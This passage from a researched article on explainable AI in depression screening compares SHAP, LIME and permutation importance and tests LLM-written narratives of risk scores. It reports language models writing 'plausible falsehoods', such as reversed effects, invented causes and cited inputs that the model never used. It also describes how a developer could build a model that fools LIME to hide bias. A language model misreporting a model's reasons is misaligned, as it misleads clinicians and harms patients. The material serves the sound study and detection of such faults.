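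| Modality | Share of the 680 features | Share of SHAP attribution, XGBoost | Loss of AUC when shuffled, LightGBM | Loss of macro-F1 when shuffled, LightGBM | Loss of AUC when shuffled, late fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 56% | 51.0% | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Voice | 22% | 43.5% | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Face | 22% | 5.5% | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

SHAP ranks the voice far above the face in the XGBoost model, while permutation ranks the face far above the voice in the LightGBM model, as measured by AUC. These results don't contradict each other, partly because the two models can rely on different features even when trained on data from the same people.

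SHAP measures how far a modality moves the scores, whether or not it moves them in the right direction, while permutation importance measures how much accuracy depends on the modality. If a model added a random number to every score, SHAP would give that number a large value, but shuffling it would not reduce accuracy on average. Some of the voice's 43.5% could therefore be noise that the model learned from a small training group.

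The voice and face features are also correlated (a canonical correlation of 0.561, where 1 would mean that some combination of the face features exactly matched some combination of the voice features). When the software shuffles one, the other still supplies some of the same information, so both can seem less important than they are. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti consider this a plausible reason for the different rankings but don't claim to have proved it.

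The models were also too weak for the rankings to mean much. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.528, so SHAP was mostly explaining scores little better than guesses. LightGBM's AUC was 0.547, and a drop of 0.057 took it to about 0.49. The ranking within one model also depends on the measure. In the late-fusion model, the face ranked first by AUC but last by macro-F1.

The researchers also ran LIME on 30 people, with a model that used only word and face data. The average total impact was 0.916 for words and 0.296 for facial and gaze features, so the face accounted for about a quarter of the total. That is much more than the 5.5% from SHAP, but the LIME model had no voice data, so the difference may come from the model rather than the method.

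SHAP and LIME describe how a model responds to its inputs, and permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on them. None of these methods measures a causal effect, such as how a patient's depression would change if her voice or face changed. Slow speech is probably an effect of depression, so teaching a patient to talk faster might lower her score without relieving her depression.

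### Unstable values

SHAP can attribute the same patient's score to different inputs when it is run again. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and the same people. In one example, the first run attributed a loan refusal mainly to the loan amount, existing credit and the length of the loan, while the second attributed the same refusal mainly to savings, the state of the current account and credit history. Such changes were common across their four datasets, even when the model was very confident.

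In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs of Tree SHAP on the same case gave identical values. For models that aren't tree-based, the developer can repeat the calculation and show the range of values. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for one patient would take less than a minute.

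The disagreement caused by retraining the model is harder to deal with. On their smaller datasets, the smallest of which had 392 people, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP. DAIC-WOZ has fewer than 200 people, so retraining is probably the bigger problem there too.

With correlated inputs, some of this instability is unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs by overall importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (with no ties). Suppose one of two equally good models relies more on pauses and the other more on speech rate. A faithful ranking has to put pauses first for one model and speech rate first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by declaring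 a tie, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

One recommendation is to average the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties as ties, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. But if only one of those models scored the patient, the average doesn't explain her score. A service can solve this by using the average of the models' scores as the risk score. If all the models use the same background data, the averaged SHAP values then exactly explain that score.

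The theorem also matters for fairness audits. In an earlier example, the number of days without watch data could act as a stand-in for poverty. If income is also an input, attributions might point to one of these inputs before retraining and the other afterwards. Comparing error rates between richer and poorer patients avoids this problem because it doesn't use attributions.

### Disagreement between SHAP and LIME

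In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, usually over which inputs mattered most, their order, or whether an input raised or lowered the score. In 86% of the answers about how to resolve such conflicts, respondents to a follow-up survey either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

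How much SHAP and LIME disagree depends on the model. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared between one and four of their top five features. The average was 4.0 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 2.5 for logistic regression. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* found a rank correlation between the two methods of 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree. Some disagreement is expected in this study because it compared LIME explanations of single cases with SHAP rankings for the whole dataset.

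*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* offers one explanation, that LIME's linear fit underrates inputs that matter mainly in combination with others. The opposite can also happen. Speech rate and bedtimes work together in the third patient's model, and once LIME favoured close versions, it gave both more weight than SHAP did.

The best reply to this objection is that the two methods describe different things. SHAP explains why the patient's score differs from the average, and LIME describes how the model behaves for cases close to hers. An explanation should state which of these it shows and always use the same method, because a clinic that switches to whichever chart looks more sensible will confirm its own expectations.

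Attribution methods can agree even when the model predicts poorly. On DAIC-WOZ, Lyberatos and colleagues found that SHAP, LIME and XGBoost's built-in importance scores all highlighted pauses, less variable pitch, quieter speech and unsteady voice quality, but the model that all three explained had an AUC of only 0.63.

### What a value doesn't reveal

Suppose a model uses only hours of sleep. Its score falls from 0.30 at six hours to 0.10 at seven, and the average score is 0.20. A patient who sleeps six and a half hours scores 0.20, so her SHAP value for sleep is zero. A doctor might conclude that sleep doesn't affect her score, but sleeping half an hour longer or shorter would change it by 0.10.

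SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's score and the average score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with this property in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these values can't, in general, do better than guessing whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Models with identical attributions for a patient can respond in opposite ways when one of her inputs changes. The result doesn't apply to linear models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributing scores to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs include just one group of correlated features.

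Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then testing the model directly. For the patient who works night shifts, the software could rerun the model with ordinary bedtimes and show the doctor the new score. This takes a few extra runs and answers the question the doctor is likely to ask. The new score is still only the model's output, not the patient's true risk, and the altered inputs have to be plausible together. Changing the patient's bedtimes but not her night-time phone use would again describe a person who could hardly exist.

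### Models that mislead the explainer

A dishonest developer could exploit the made-up people in LIME and Kernel SHAP by building a model that recognises unrealistic combinations of inputs. For example, the model might base its score on postcode for real patients, but on sleep and speech for the made-up ones. Since the explanation comes largely from the made-up cases, the model would seem to rely on sleep and speech. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier work showing that this trick can hide a model's bias behind harmless-looking explanations.

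A hospital buying a commercial system can't rely on the usual reply that this requires intent and that most developers of screening tools have no reason to do it. It can protect itself by testing the model on real patients, for example by comparing pairs with similar health data but different postcodes. It should not accept the vendor's own SHAP charts as evidence of fairness.

### Models that need no explainer

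Another response to all these problems is to use a model simple enough to read. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results on the log-odds scale, so the calculation is its own explanation. Kandala and colleagues treat such models as the baseline for judging whether a more complex model is justified, although they believe simple models are not powerful enough for complex data.

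The case for simple models is strong on the small interview datasets. After Hamza-Cherif and Settouti removed the leakage, the complex models they tested barely beat guessing, so using a simple model instead would sacrifice little accuracy. Lyberatos and colleagues did seem to lose some accuracy by using only named speech features, though leakage may have helped some of the neural networks in their comparison. A sensible rule is to fit the simple model first and accept a complex one only if it does clearly better on patients from another site.

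A logistic regression on 384 embedding numbers is simple enough to calculate by hand but impossible to interpret. Correlated inputs are also a problem for simple models. Lasso, a version of regression that sets many weights to zero, may keep one of two nearly identical inputs and drop the other, and Caraker and colleagues show that its rankings are among the most distorted. Between simple models and opaque ones are the symptom-based Bayesian network described earlier and the networks proposed in *Sum-of-Parts*, which learn groups of features and calculate the prediction from the groups' contributions, so the attribution is part of the prediction instead of a later estimate.

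### What attributions can support

Attributions are most useful to developers looking for mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online posts about Christianity and atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In another experiment, they trained a model to tell wolves from huskies on photos chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of them trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

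The same approach can find shortcuts in speech data. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, applied SHAP to a model that detects dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, in the TORGO dataset. The most important features measured loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After the researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings, the model did as well as before (a weighted F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.82 before) but relied mainly on features related to resonance and the distribution of sound energy.

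SHAP could not show whether those features reflected the disorder or the recording conditions. Jouaiti and Ma tested this by training models on only the parts of the recordings without speech, and on TORGO these models reached 0.90. Silence can't contain slurred speech, so the recordings must differ between the groups in some other way. An attribution is therefore useful for finding a suspicious feature, but confirming the problem takes an experiment.

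The result for depression is harder to interpret. On E-DAIC, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.74 on silence and between 0.66 and 0.75 on full recordings. But about three-quarters of the participants aren't depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66. The similar results may mean that the models learned the recording conditions, or that they learned very little from either kind of audio.

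Some developers also use attributions to choose features. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and Lleida (2026) selected speech features with SHAP and LIME, then checked them with significance tests and comparisons between demographic groups. Their best model was 82% accurate on E-DAIC. On the official test set of 56 people, that would be 46 classified correctly, compared with 39 if everyone were labelled as not depressed. To avoid leakage, attributions used to choose features have to come from the training group alone.

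Attributions can show that a model described as multimodal depends mostly on one or two kinds of data. In Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's XGBoost model, the face accounted for only 5.5% of the SHAP total. Retraining a model without a modality is a way to check such a result. With words and voice alone, XGBoost's macro-F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.524, while its AUC fell from 0.528 to 0.507. Both differences are small compared with the variation between test groups, so a clinic using that model would have had no good reason to film its patients.

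## Having a language model write the explanation

The third invented patient has a score of 0.55 and three SHAP values: 0.16 for her speech rate, 0.15 for her recent visits to the doctor and 0.14 for her irregular bedtimes. A language model then turns these numbers into a paragraph that her doctor can read in a few seconds. It receives only a prompt and has no access to the predictive model, so anything it adds about how the score was produced is a guess.

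### What goes into the prompt

The prompt starts with the score, an estimated risk of current depression of 0.55, along with the average of 0.10 and the follow-up threshold of 0.25. It then lists the most important inputs in a table, sorted by the size of their SHAP values.

| Input | Her value | Average | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech rate | 104 words a minute | 150 | +0.16 |
| Visits to the doctor, past six months | 6 | 2 | +0.15 |
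| Variation in bedtime | 2.5 hours | 0.8 hours | +0.14 |

Without the averages, the language model would have to guess whether 104 words a minute is slow. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the same columns and adds a short description of each input (XAI stands for explainable AI).

Developers can also give the language model retrieved clinical guidance, as Kandala and colleagues propose. Ahmed and colleagues retrieved only statistics about their patients and model. A passage on what to do after a positive screening result seems useful. A list of the symptoms of depression is riskier, because the language model may connect "sleep problems" in the list with a patient's "irregular bedtimes".

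The instructions come last. He and Martens asked for at most ten sentences about the four most important inputs. Asking for eight inputs instead reduced accuracy, though only very slightly for the best model. For screening, the instructions should also tell the language model to use only the numbers supplied, name any missing data stream, and not give a diagnosis or a cause.

### One good narrative and three bad ones

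A good narrative for this patient could read:

> The model estimates a risk of current depression of 0.55. The average is 0.10, and the practice follows up anyone above 0.25. Three inputs raised the score by similar amounts: slow speech (104 words a minute, compared with an average of 150), frequent visits to the doctor (six in six months, compared with an average of two) and irregular bedtimes (varying by 2.5 hours, compared with an average of 0.8). These inputs explain the model's score but not her state of mind, and the score is not a diagnosis.

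The next table shows three ways to get it wrong.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order | "Irregular bedtimes were the main reason for her score, followed by recent visits and slow speech." | Bedtimes contributed least |
| Wrong direction | "Her six recent visits to the doctor are protective and lowered her score." | The visits raised it by 0.15 |
| Invented cause | "Slow speech, recent visits and irregular bedtimes raised her score. Poor sleep is causing her depression." | Nobody has established that she is depressed or sleeps badly, and SHAP values don't measure causes |

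The wrong order does little harm here, because the contributions differ by only 0.01 and running SHAP again could change their order. The wrong direction is worse, because it gives the doctor a reason to worry less. If the visits had lowered the score by 0.15, the patient would have scored 0.25 instead of 0.55. The invented cause is the most dangerous, since a doctor who believes it might treat the patient's sleep and not look for other causes.

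Language models are prone to this last mistake partly because developers ask for something close to it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a good narrative as a story with cause-and-effect relationships between the inputs and the model's decision. A language model writing such a story can easily turn "irregular bedtimes raised the score" into "irregular sleep made her depressed".

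### The emergency department study

*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the study first released as a preprint in 2025. The study covers 42,464 visits by 27,904 adults to one academic hospital in the southern United States between 2018 and 2022. Every visit ended with a diagnosis of a mental or behavioural disorder, and the patient came back within 30 days after 27% of visits.

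The small, 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 sorted patients' complaints and circumstances before the scoring step. After seeing ten examples, it put complaints into the right one of five categories 88% of the time, compared with 63% for the best conventional method. For habits and circumstances, its F1 score was 0.96 for alcohol and tobacco but only 0.67 for the home environment.

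Adding these features raised the AUC of an XGBoost model from 0.74 to 0.76. The area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all cut-offs, rose from 0.58 to 0.61 (random guessing would give 0.27). The final model caught 34% of the returns, and 70% of the visits it flagged led to a return. A simple rule based on recent visits, substance abuse and triage urgency had an AUC of 0.68.

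The gain from the language model is small, and the AUCs may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned the model on the same data they used for the final results. They also don't say whether they kept all of a patient's visits in either the training data or the test data.

The prompt for the narratives contained the patient's data, the ranked SHAP values, the score ranges for low and high risk, and statistics on the whole group. The language model could therefore write that four visits in two months was far above the average of 1.03 and was the main reason for a high score. The article names the model that extracted the features, but its main text doesn't name the one that wrote the narratives.

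Ahmed and colleagues state that the language model only rephrases the predictive model's output, but they also describe it as linking patients' characteristics to established medical knowledge, which is more than rephrasing. Their reviewers judged these links by whether they were medically plausible. A narrative could therefore attribute a fast heart rate to a worsening psychiatric illness and pass the review, even though nothing in the SHAP values supports this explanation.

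The two reviewers found one error in 100 narratives, the 92 that should have been 93. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate therefore runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A practice that flags 248 of every 1,000 patients could expect between almost no faulty narratives and about 13 for every 1,000 patients.

The review was also less demanding than it sounds. The preprint calls the reviewers experts, but the journal article identifies them as a medical student and a graduate student in informatics. Their result was the same, 99 out of 100, for factual accuracy, clinical consistency, logical coherence and agreement with SHAP. Writing 92 instead of 93 shouldn't count against logical coherence, so they may have given each narrative one overall verdict. They also checked only that the input a narrative named as most important was "at or near the top" of the SHAP plot, so the invented narrative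 with the wrong order might have passed.

The article's example of a statement to verify is that 92% of patients with an elevated heart rate return within 30 days. That figure can't be right for the article's patients. About 15% of their visits involved a fast heart rate, so if it were right, flagging all of those visits would catch half of the returns with a precision of 0.92, much better than the model itself. The example may be hypothetical, but if a prompt contained such a figure, a narrative that copied it correctly would count as accurate. Developers therefore need to check the statistics they supply as well as the generated text.

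Missing information can also mislead. Some of the most influential inputs were "unclear" categories for exercise and home environment, which covered 60% and 69% of visits. "Unclear" mostly means that nobody recorded the information, and Ahmed and colleagues advise making this clear in explanations. Otherwise, a language model could write that an "unclear home situation" raised the patient's risk, which sounds like a fact about her life.

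Ahmed and colleagues have not yet tested how the narratives affect clinicians. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a five-year follow-up project with nearly $4 million in federal funding. Researchers will predict returns over periods from 24 hours to 90 days, test the models at two medical centres, check the explanations for invented content and bias, and run a pilot in the emergency department. A randomised trial would come later.

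Kandala and colleagues cite this study as work on suicide risk and report that its narratives followed SAFE-T, a five-step guide to assessing that risk. SAFE-T does not appear in the preprint, the main text of the journal article, or the abstract of the July 2025 revision, *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2025). In all three versions, the study predicts returns to the emergency department. It is not a precedent for explaining suicide risk, because inputs that predict another visit may be weak indicators of that risk.

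### Checking each narrative automatically

No clinic can have two people read every narrative before a doctor sees it. Kandala and colleagues call for automated checks of faithfulness, and He and Martens have built one. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the narrative and lists each input it mentions, with its rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the score) and its value.
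2. Ordinary software compares this list with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch.
3. The language model that wrote the narrative receives the report and revises the text, and the check runs again.

The accuracy for rank, sign or value is the share of inputs that match the table. If a narrative doesn't state a value, the check counts it as correct. Applied to the invented patient, it gives these results:

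| Narrative | Rank | Sign | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong order | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong direction | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Invented cause | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The check gives its lowest score to the least harmful fault and misses the most dangerous one, an invented cause. Developers can fix the first problem by treating nearly equal contributions as ties. An invented cause is harder to catch because it has no row in the table. In one of He and Martens's examples, a model predicts whether a team's player will be man of the match, and the explanation describes the team's fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline". The check doesn't flag this, although the model's only information about the fouls was their number. A clinic could add a search for words such as "causing" and "due to", or a second check that the table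 supports every sentence.

He and Martens tested their system on 100 cases from five public datasets. Two were about health (diabetes and stroke), but none was about mental health. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first versions of the narratives, and about 30 of the 100 contained errors. Five other models then each had two chances to revise them. The table shows how many narratives still had errors, depending on the feedback the writing model received.

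| Model | List of errors only | Errors, with corrections worded by a language model | Errors, with corrections worded by fixed rules | Corrections worded by a language model, plus advice on smoother prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

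He and Martens report that the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3 after three rounds, a 90% reduction. This was the best result from 25 combinations, and they deliberately started with the worst of four sets of narratives to leave room for improvement. Even so, only 42 of 500 narratives still had errors when fixed rules worded the corrections, so the method works with several models. Using a language model to word the corrections brought no overall benefit (44 of 500 still had errors).

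Asking for smoother prose undid most of the improvement. The reviewer sometimes suggested grouping related inputs, which changed their order, or reversing the stated effect of an input to fit common sense. A developer who edits narratives for readability should therefore run the check after the last edit.

The check also reported errors in narratives that were arguably correct, because they used vague words such as "slightly" and "minor", so the true number of faulty narratives was lower than the table shows. Letting five models vote on what a narrative meant reduced the best result from 3 faulty narratives to 1. He and Martens didn't look for errors that the check had missed, because earlier research had found none. The revisions stop as soon as the check finds nothing wrong, so an error it misses will reach the doctor.

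Ahmed and colleagues found 1 faulty narrative in 100, while He and Martens started with 30 in 100. Much of the gap is probably due to how strict the checks were. The reviewers in Ahmed's hospital study accepted an approximate order, but He and Martens's automatic check requires an exact one.

### When a language model corrects the table

Some errors persist because the SHAP table contradicts common sense. In one of He and Martens's cases, the absence of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance.

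Van den Bulck and colleagues, from the same university, studied these errors in more detail. They used four datasets on credit, employment and education and chose 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each. Five language models explained each prediction using the three most important inputs. A sixth model extracted the rank, sign and value of each input from the explanations. The researchers checked 100 explanations by hand and found that the sixth model had extracted everything correctly from 94.

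| Model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

These percentages are per input. If errors are independent, a sign accuracy of 98.6% means that about 4% of narratives with three inputs contain at least one wrong direction. At 71.2%, about 64% do. Newer models are available and probably make fewer mistakes.

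Most of the sign errors (86%) presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the employment data, for example, one to five years of experience lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote that it raised the risk, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability.

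Some models also invented reasons when the table contained none. In a third of the student cases, the prediction was unfavourable even though the three most important inputs all favoured the student. In these cases, two models presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past.

The same can happen in screening. Suppose the SHAP values compare patients with a research dataset whose average score is 0.30, and the clinic follows up anyone above 0.25. A patient who scores 0.27 is flagged even though her inputs, taken together, lowered her score. A language model asked to explain why she needs an assessment may invent a reason.

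The language model is also likely to write plausible falsehoods about speech features. In one of the datasets that Lyberatos and colleagues used, depressed speakers paused less than others. A model trained on it might lower a patient's score for long pauses, but a language model could easily follow the usual finding, that depressed people pause more, and write that the pauses raised the score. This would hide the odd attribution from the doctor, which is often the first sign that a model has learned something wrong. Telling the language model to make the narrative "clinically sensible" increases this risk.

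### Narratives that differ between groups

Plausible falsehoods don't affect everyone equally. In the employment data, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore correctly stated whether the most important input raised or lowered the prediction for 37% of women and 70% of men. Changing an employee's stated age made almost no difference to such errors, so they came from the person's data rather than from the language model's bias about the group. The two most accurate models showed no significant gaps between groups.

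Even with the best models, the group label did affect the narratives' content and tone. In the narratives for 38% of non-white law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers changed the non-white applicants' race to white, the rate fell to 10%. These disclaimers took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their school results, but only when it was given their sex.

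The finding most relevant to mental health is that GPT-4o mini sometimes cited information that the predictive model never used. The prompts for the student data included each student's health, with a note that the predictive model had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others, and in nearly half of these cases it claimed that health had affected the result. The design by Kandala and colleagues would give the language model the patient's whole history, including much that the risk score doesn't use. The explanation might then attribute a score to a divorce that is in the notes but had no effect on the calculation. It is safer to keep such facts out of the prompt, or to print them under a separate heading such as "Also in the record".

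Leaving race, sex and age out of the prompt removed most of the differences in content and tone but not the plausible falsehoods. With this information withheld, only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups. A screening service can't always withhold it, because age and sex are often inputs to the risk model and may have SHAP values of their own. The service may also prefer to run a small model on its own computers rather than send psychiatric records to an outside company, and the small models in this study were the least faithful. Such a service should check every narrative and compare error rates between groups of patients.

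### Fixed templates

Software can also write the explanation without a language model. A template is a sentence with gaps, which the software fills from the SHAP table:

> Estimated risk: [score] (average [average]; follow-up above [threshold]). Raised the score: [input] ([value]; average [average]), …. Lowered the score: [input] ….

For the third patient, this would produce nearly the same content as the good narrative. The order, signs and numbers come straight from the table, so they are wrong only if the code is. A mistake in the code would affect many patients and be easy to find. Patients with the same values get the same words whatever their race or sex. The data never leave the clinic, and the wording doesn't change when a company updates its language model.

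Ahmed and colleagues object that templates require hand-written rules for each subject, which makes them hard to extend. This is a serious problem for a model with thousands of inputs. But the 82 named speech features that Lyberatos and colleagues used would need only about 164 short phrases, one for a high and one for a low value of each feature. A clinician could review all of them in an afternoon and remove any that suggest a cause.

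A language model whose output is checked costs little to set up but more to run. Writing a narrative and revising it twice, with a check each time, takes up to six calls to a language model, or 18 if five models vote on each check. The revisions can make the text more like a template. In the man-of-the-match example, the revision replaced vague wording with phrases such as "the third most important feature", which made the order of the features easier to check.

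Language models have the advantage when an explanation has to combine details that nobody could list in advance, such as a remark in the notes that explains the irregular bedtimes. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which lay readers preferred narratives to SHAP charts, but this doesn't show that they would prefer narratives to a well-written template. The clinical experts in the study by Fong and colleagues rated a single sentence selected by software almost as highly as a chart with a generated narrative. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, also consider it uncertain how much language models in critical care gain from receiving a risk score and SHAP values.

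For most screening services, it is sensible to start with a template that gives the score, the order of the factors behind it, and whether each factor raises or lowers it. A language model could then add a separate passage on the patient's record, with a link to each note it mentions. If a service wants the whole explanation in flowing prose, it can have the model write a narrative, check it, and show the template instead if the narrative still fails the check after two revisions.

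## Testing whether the explanation is right and whether it helps

Checking a narrative against its SHAP table catches reversed signs, wrong numbers and inputs in the wrong order. It can't show whether the table accurately describes the model, whether the model is right about the patient, or whether reading the text helps a doctor make a better decision, so each of these needs its own test.

| Link | Question | Test |
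| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative to attribution | Does the text report the attributions correctly? | Compare the text with the SHAP table |
| Attribution to model | Do the attributions describe how the model behaves? | Change the inputs and rerun the model |
| Model to patient | Does the score match the patient's condition? | Interview patients without knowing their scores |
| Patient information to decision | Does a doctor who knows the patient's history decide better with the explanation? | Randomly assign doctors to different formats and check their decisions |

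A system can do very well on one link and poorly on another. In the emergency department study by Ahmed and colleagues, 99 of 100 narratives were correct, but that result covers only the link from narrative to attribution. The model behind the narratives missed about two-thirds of the patients who came back.

Kandala and colleagues list five things to measure in a clinical explanation: fidelity to the model, whether users understand it, whether it leads to better decisions, whether it gives users the right amount of trust, and whether they can read it in the time they have. They note that researchers rarely measure all five together. None of the five directly measures whether the score is right about the patient, although a study of decisions would probably show if the score were often wrong.

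### A faithful explanation of a false alarm

At a positive predictive value of 26%, 74 of every 100 people flagged for depression don't have it. If a language model describes the attributions for all 100 without a mistake, the 74 get explanations as fluent and accurate as those given to the 26 who are depressed.

One of the 74 might be a man with untreated sleep apnoea, which interrupts his breathing at night. He is tired, speaks slowly, goes to bed at odd hours and has seen his doctor five times about headaches. The model gives him a score of 0.41, and the narrative correctly lists slow speech, irregular bedtimes and frequent visits as the main reasons. A doctor who knows that depression can cause all three may well find this explanation convincing.

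SHAP gives reasons like these for every flagged patient, depressed or not. In the hypothetical practice, the average score is 0.12 and the threshold is 0.25, so a flagged patient's SHAP values always add up to more than 0.13. Correcting the one faulty narrative in 100 that Ahmed and colleagues' reviewers found would not remove any of the 74 false alarms.

The man's score isn't necessarily a mistake. Of 100 people whom a well-calibrated model scores at 0.41, about 59 aren't depressed. But the narrative explains only why his score is high, not how often such scores are false alarms. Developers can fix part of this by adding a standard sentence, such as "About one in four people flagged here turn out to be depressed", if they have measured that figure locally.

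### Testing the attributions against the model

Developers can test an attribution by hiding an input and running the model again. For the third invented patient, hiding her speech rate lowers the expected score by 0.22, her bedtimes by 0.20 and her recent visits by 0.15. SHAP ranks visits just above bedtimes, but this test ranks bedtimes clearly higher.

Neither ranking is wrong, because SHAP splits the joint effect of speech rate and bedtimes between them, whereas hiding either one removes all of it. A mismatch for one patient is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method. A more informative test hides the three top-ranked inputs for each of several hundred patients and compares the average fall in the score with the fall from hiding three inputs at random. If the falls are about equal, the doctor learns nothing about the model from the ranking. Correlated inputs complicate this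 test, as they do SHAP.

### When a language model supplies both the score and the evidence

Without a separate predictive model, there is no SHAP table to check. Loweimi and colleagues examined what developers can still measure. Their 111 speakers, aged 21 to 86 with a median age of 62, described their daily lives during the COVID-19 lockdown in Scotland and completed the HADS questionnaire on the same day. The researchers gave three language models four versions of each transcript, one typed by people and three produced by Whisper speech recognisers of different sizes, which got 8.6%, 9.3% and 10.1% of the words wrong. Each language model scored every version three times and listed the keywords that had influenced its scores.

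The table shows the results for depression. Agreement between runs is an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Phi-4 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between runs, human transcripts | 0.89 or higher | About 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Agreement between runs, 10.1% of words wrong | 0.89 or higher | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Rank correlation with speakers' own HADS scores, human transcripts | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
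| Rank correlation with speakers' own HADS scores, 10.1% of words wrong | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Cited keywords found in the transcript | 94% | 95% | 81% |
| Overlap of keywords between runs (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Transcription errors changed Phi-4's and Gemma's scores by an average of 0.5 to 1 point on a scale of 0 to 21, and Llama's by 1.5 to 2 points. Llama's larger shift matters because the borderline range is only three points wide. Llama was also the least stable on anxiety, where agreement between its runs fell from 0.75 to 0.36. The differences between language models were much larger than those between speech recognisers, so a developer with limited time should probably focus on choosing the language model.

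Across both conditions, 77% to 95% of the cited keywords were grounded, meaning that they or something very close to them appeared in the transcript. Llama had the lowest share because it often gave clinical labels, such as "lack of motivation", instead of the speaker's words. The prompt gave that phrase as an example of a sign of depression, so Llama may sometimes have been repeating its instructions.

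A keyword can be grounded in the transcript and still be bad evidence. Phi-4 too readily treated "erm" as a sign of anxiety, but a groundedness check would have passed it because the word was in the transcripts. Here too, the prompt had suggested the evidence by listing "erm" as a hesitation marker.

The models agreed more on scores than on reasons, especially for depression. Phi-4 and Gemma's rankings of the speakers were about as similar for depression (0.84) as for anxiety (0.87), but the overlap between different models' keywords was 0.07 to 0.17 for depression and 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety. Overlap is the number of shared keywords divided by the number of different keywords in both lists. If two models list ten keywords each, an overlap of 0.25 means that they share four, and 0.07 means that they share one or two. Some of the difference may arise because models pick different words from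 the same passage. Even so, a clinic that switched from Phi-4 to Gemma would see similar scores but mostly different reasons for them.

Loweimi and colleagues recommend averaging three runs and treating only keywords that recur across runs or models as robust evidence. Recurrence makes a keyword less likely to be a fluke, but models can make the same mistake. Phi-4 and Gemma agreed with each other on anxiety far more closely than either agreed with the speakers' own answers (0.47 and 0.48). Either both models wrongly link some of the same ways of talking to anxiety, or two minutes of speech doesn't contain much of what the questionnaire measures.

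A more direct test is to delete the cited words from the transcript and run the model again, then do the same with an equal number of other words. If both deletions change the score by the same amount, the cited words weren't the reason for the score.

### Which formats clinicians prefer

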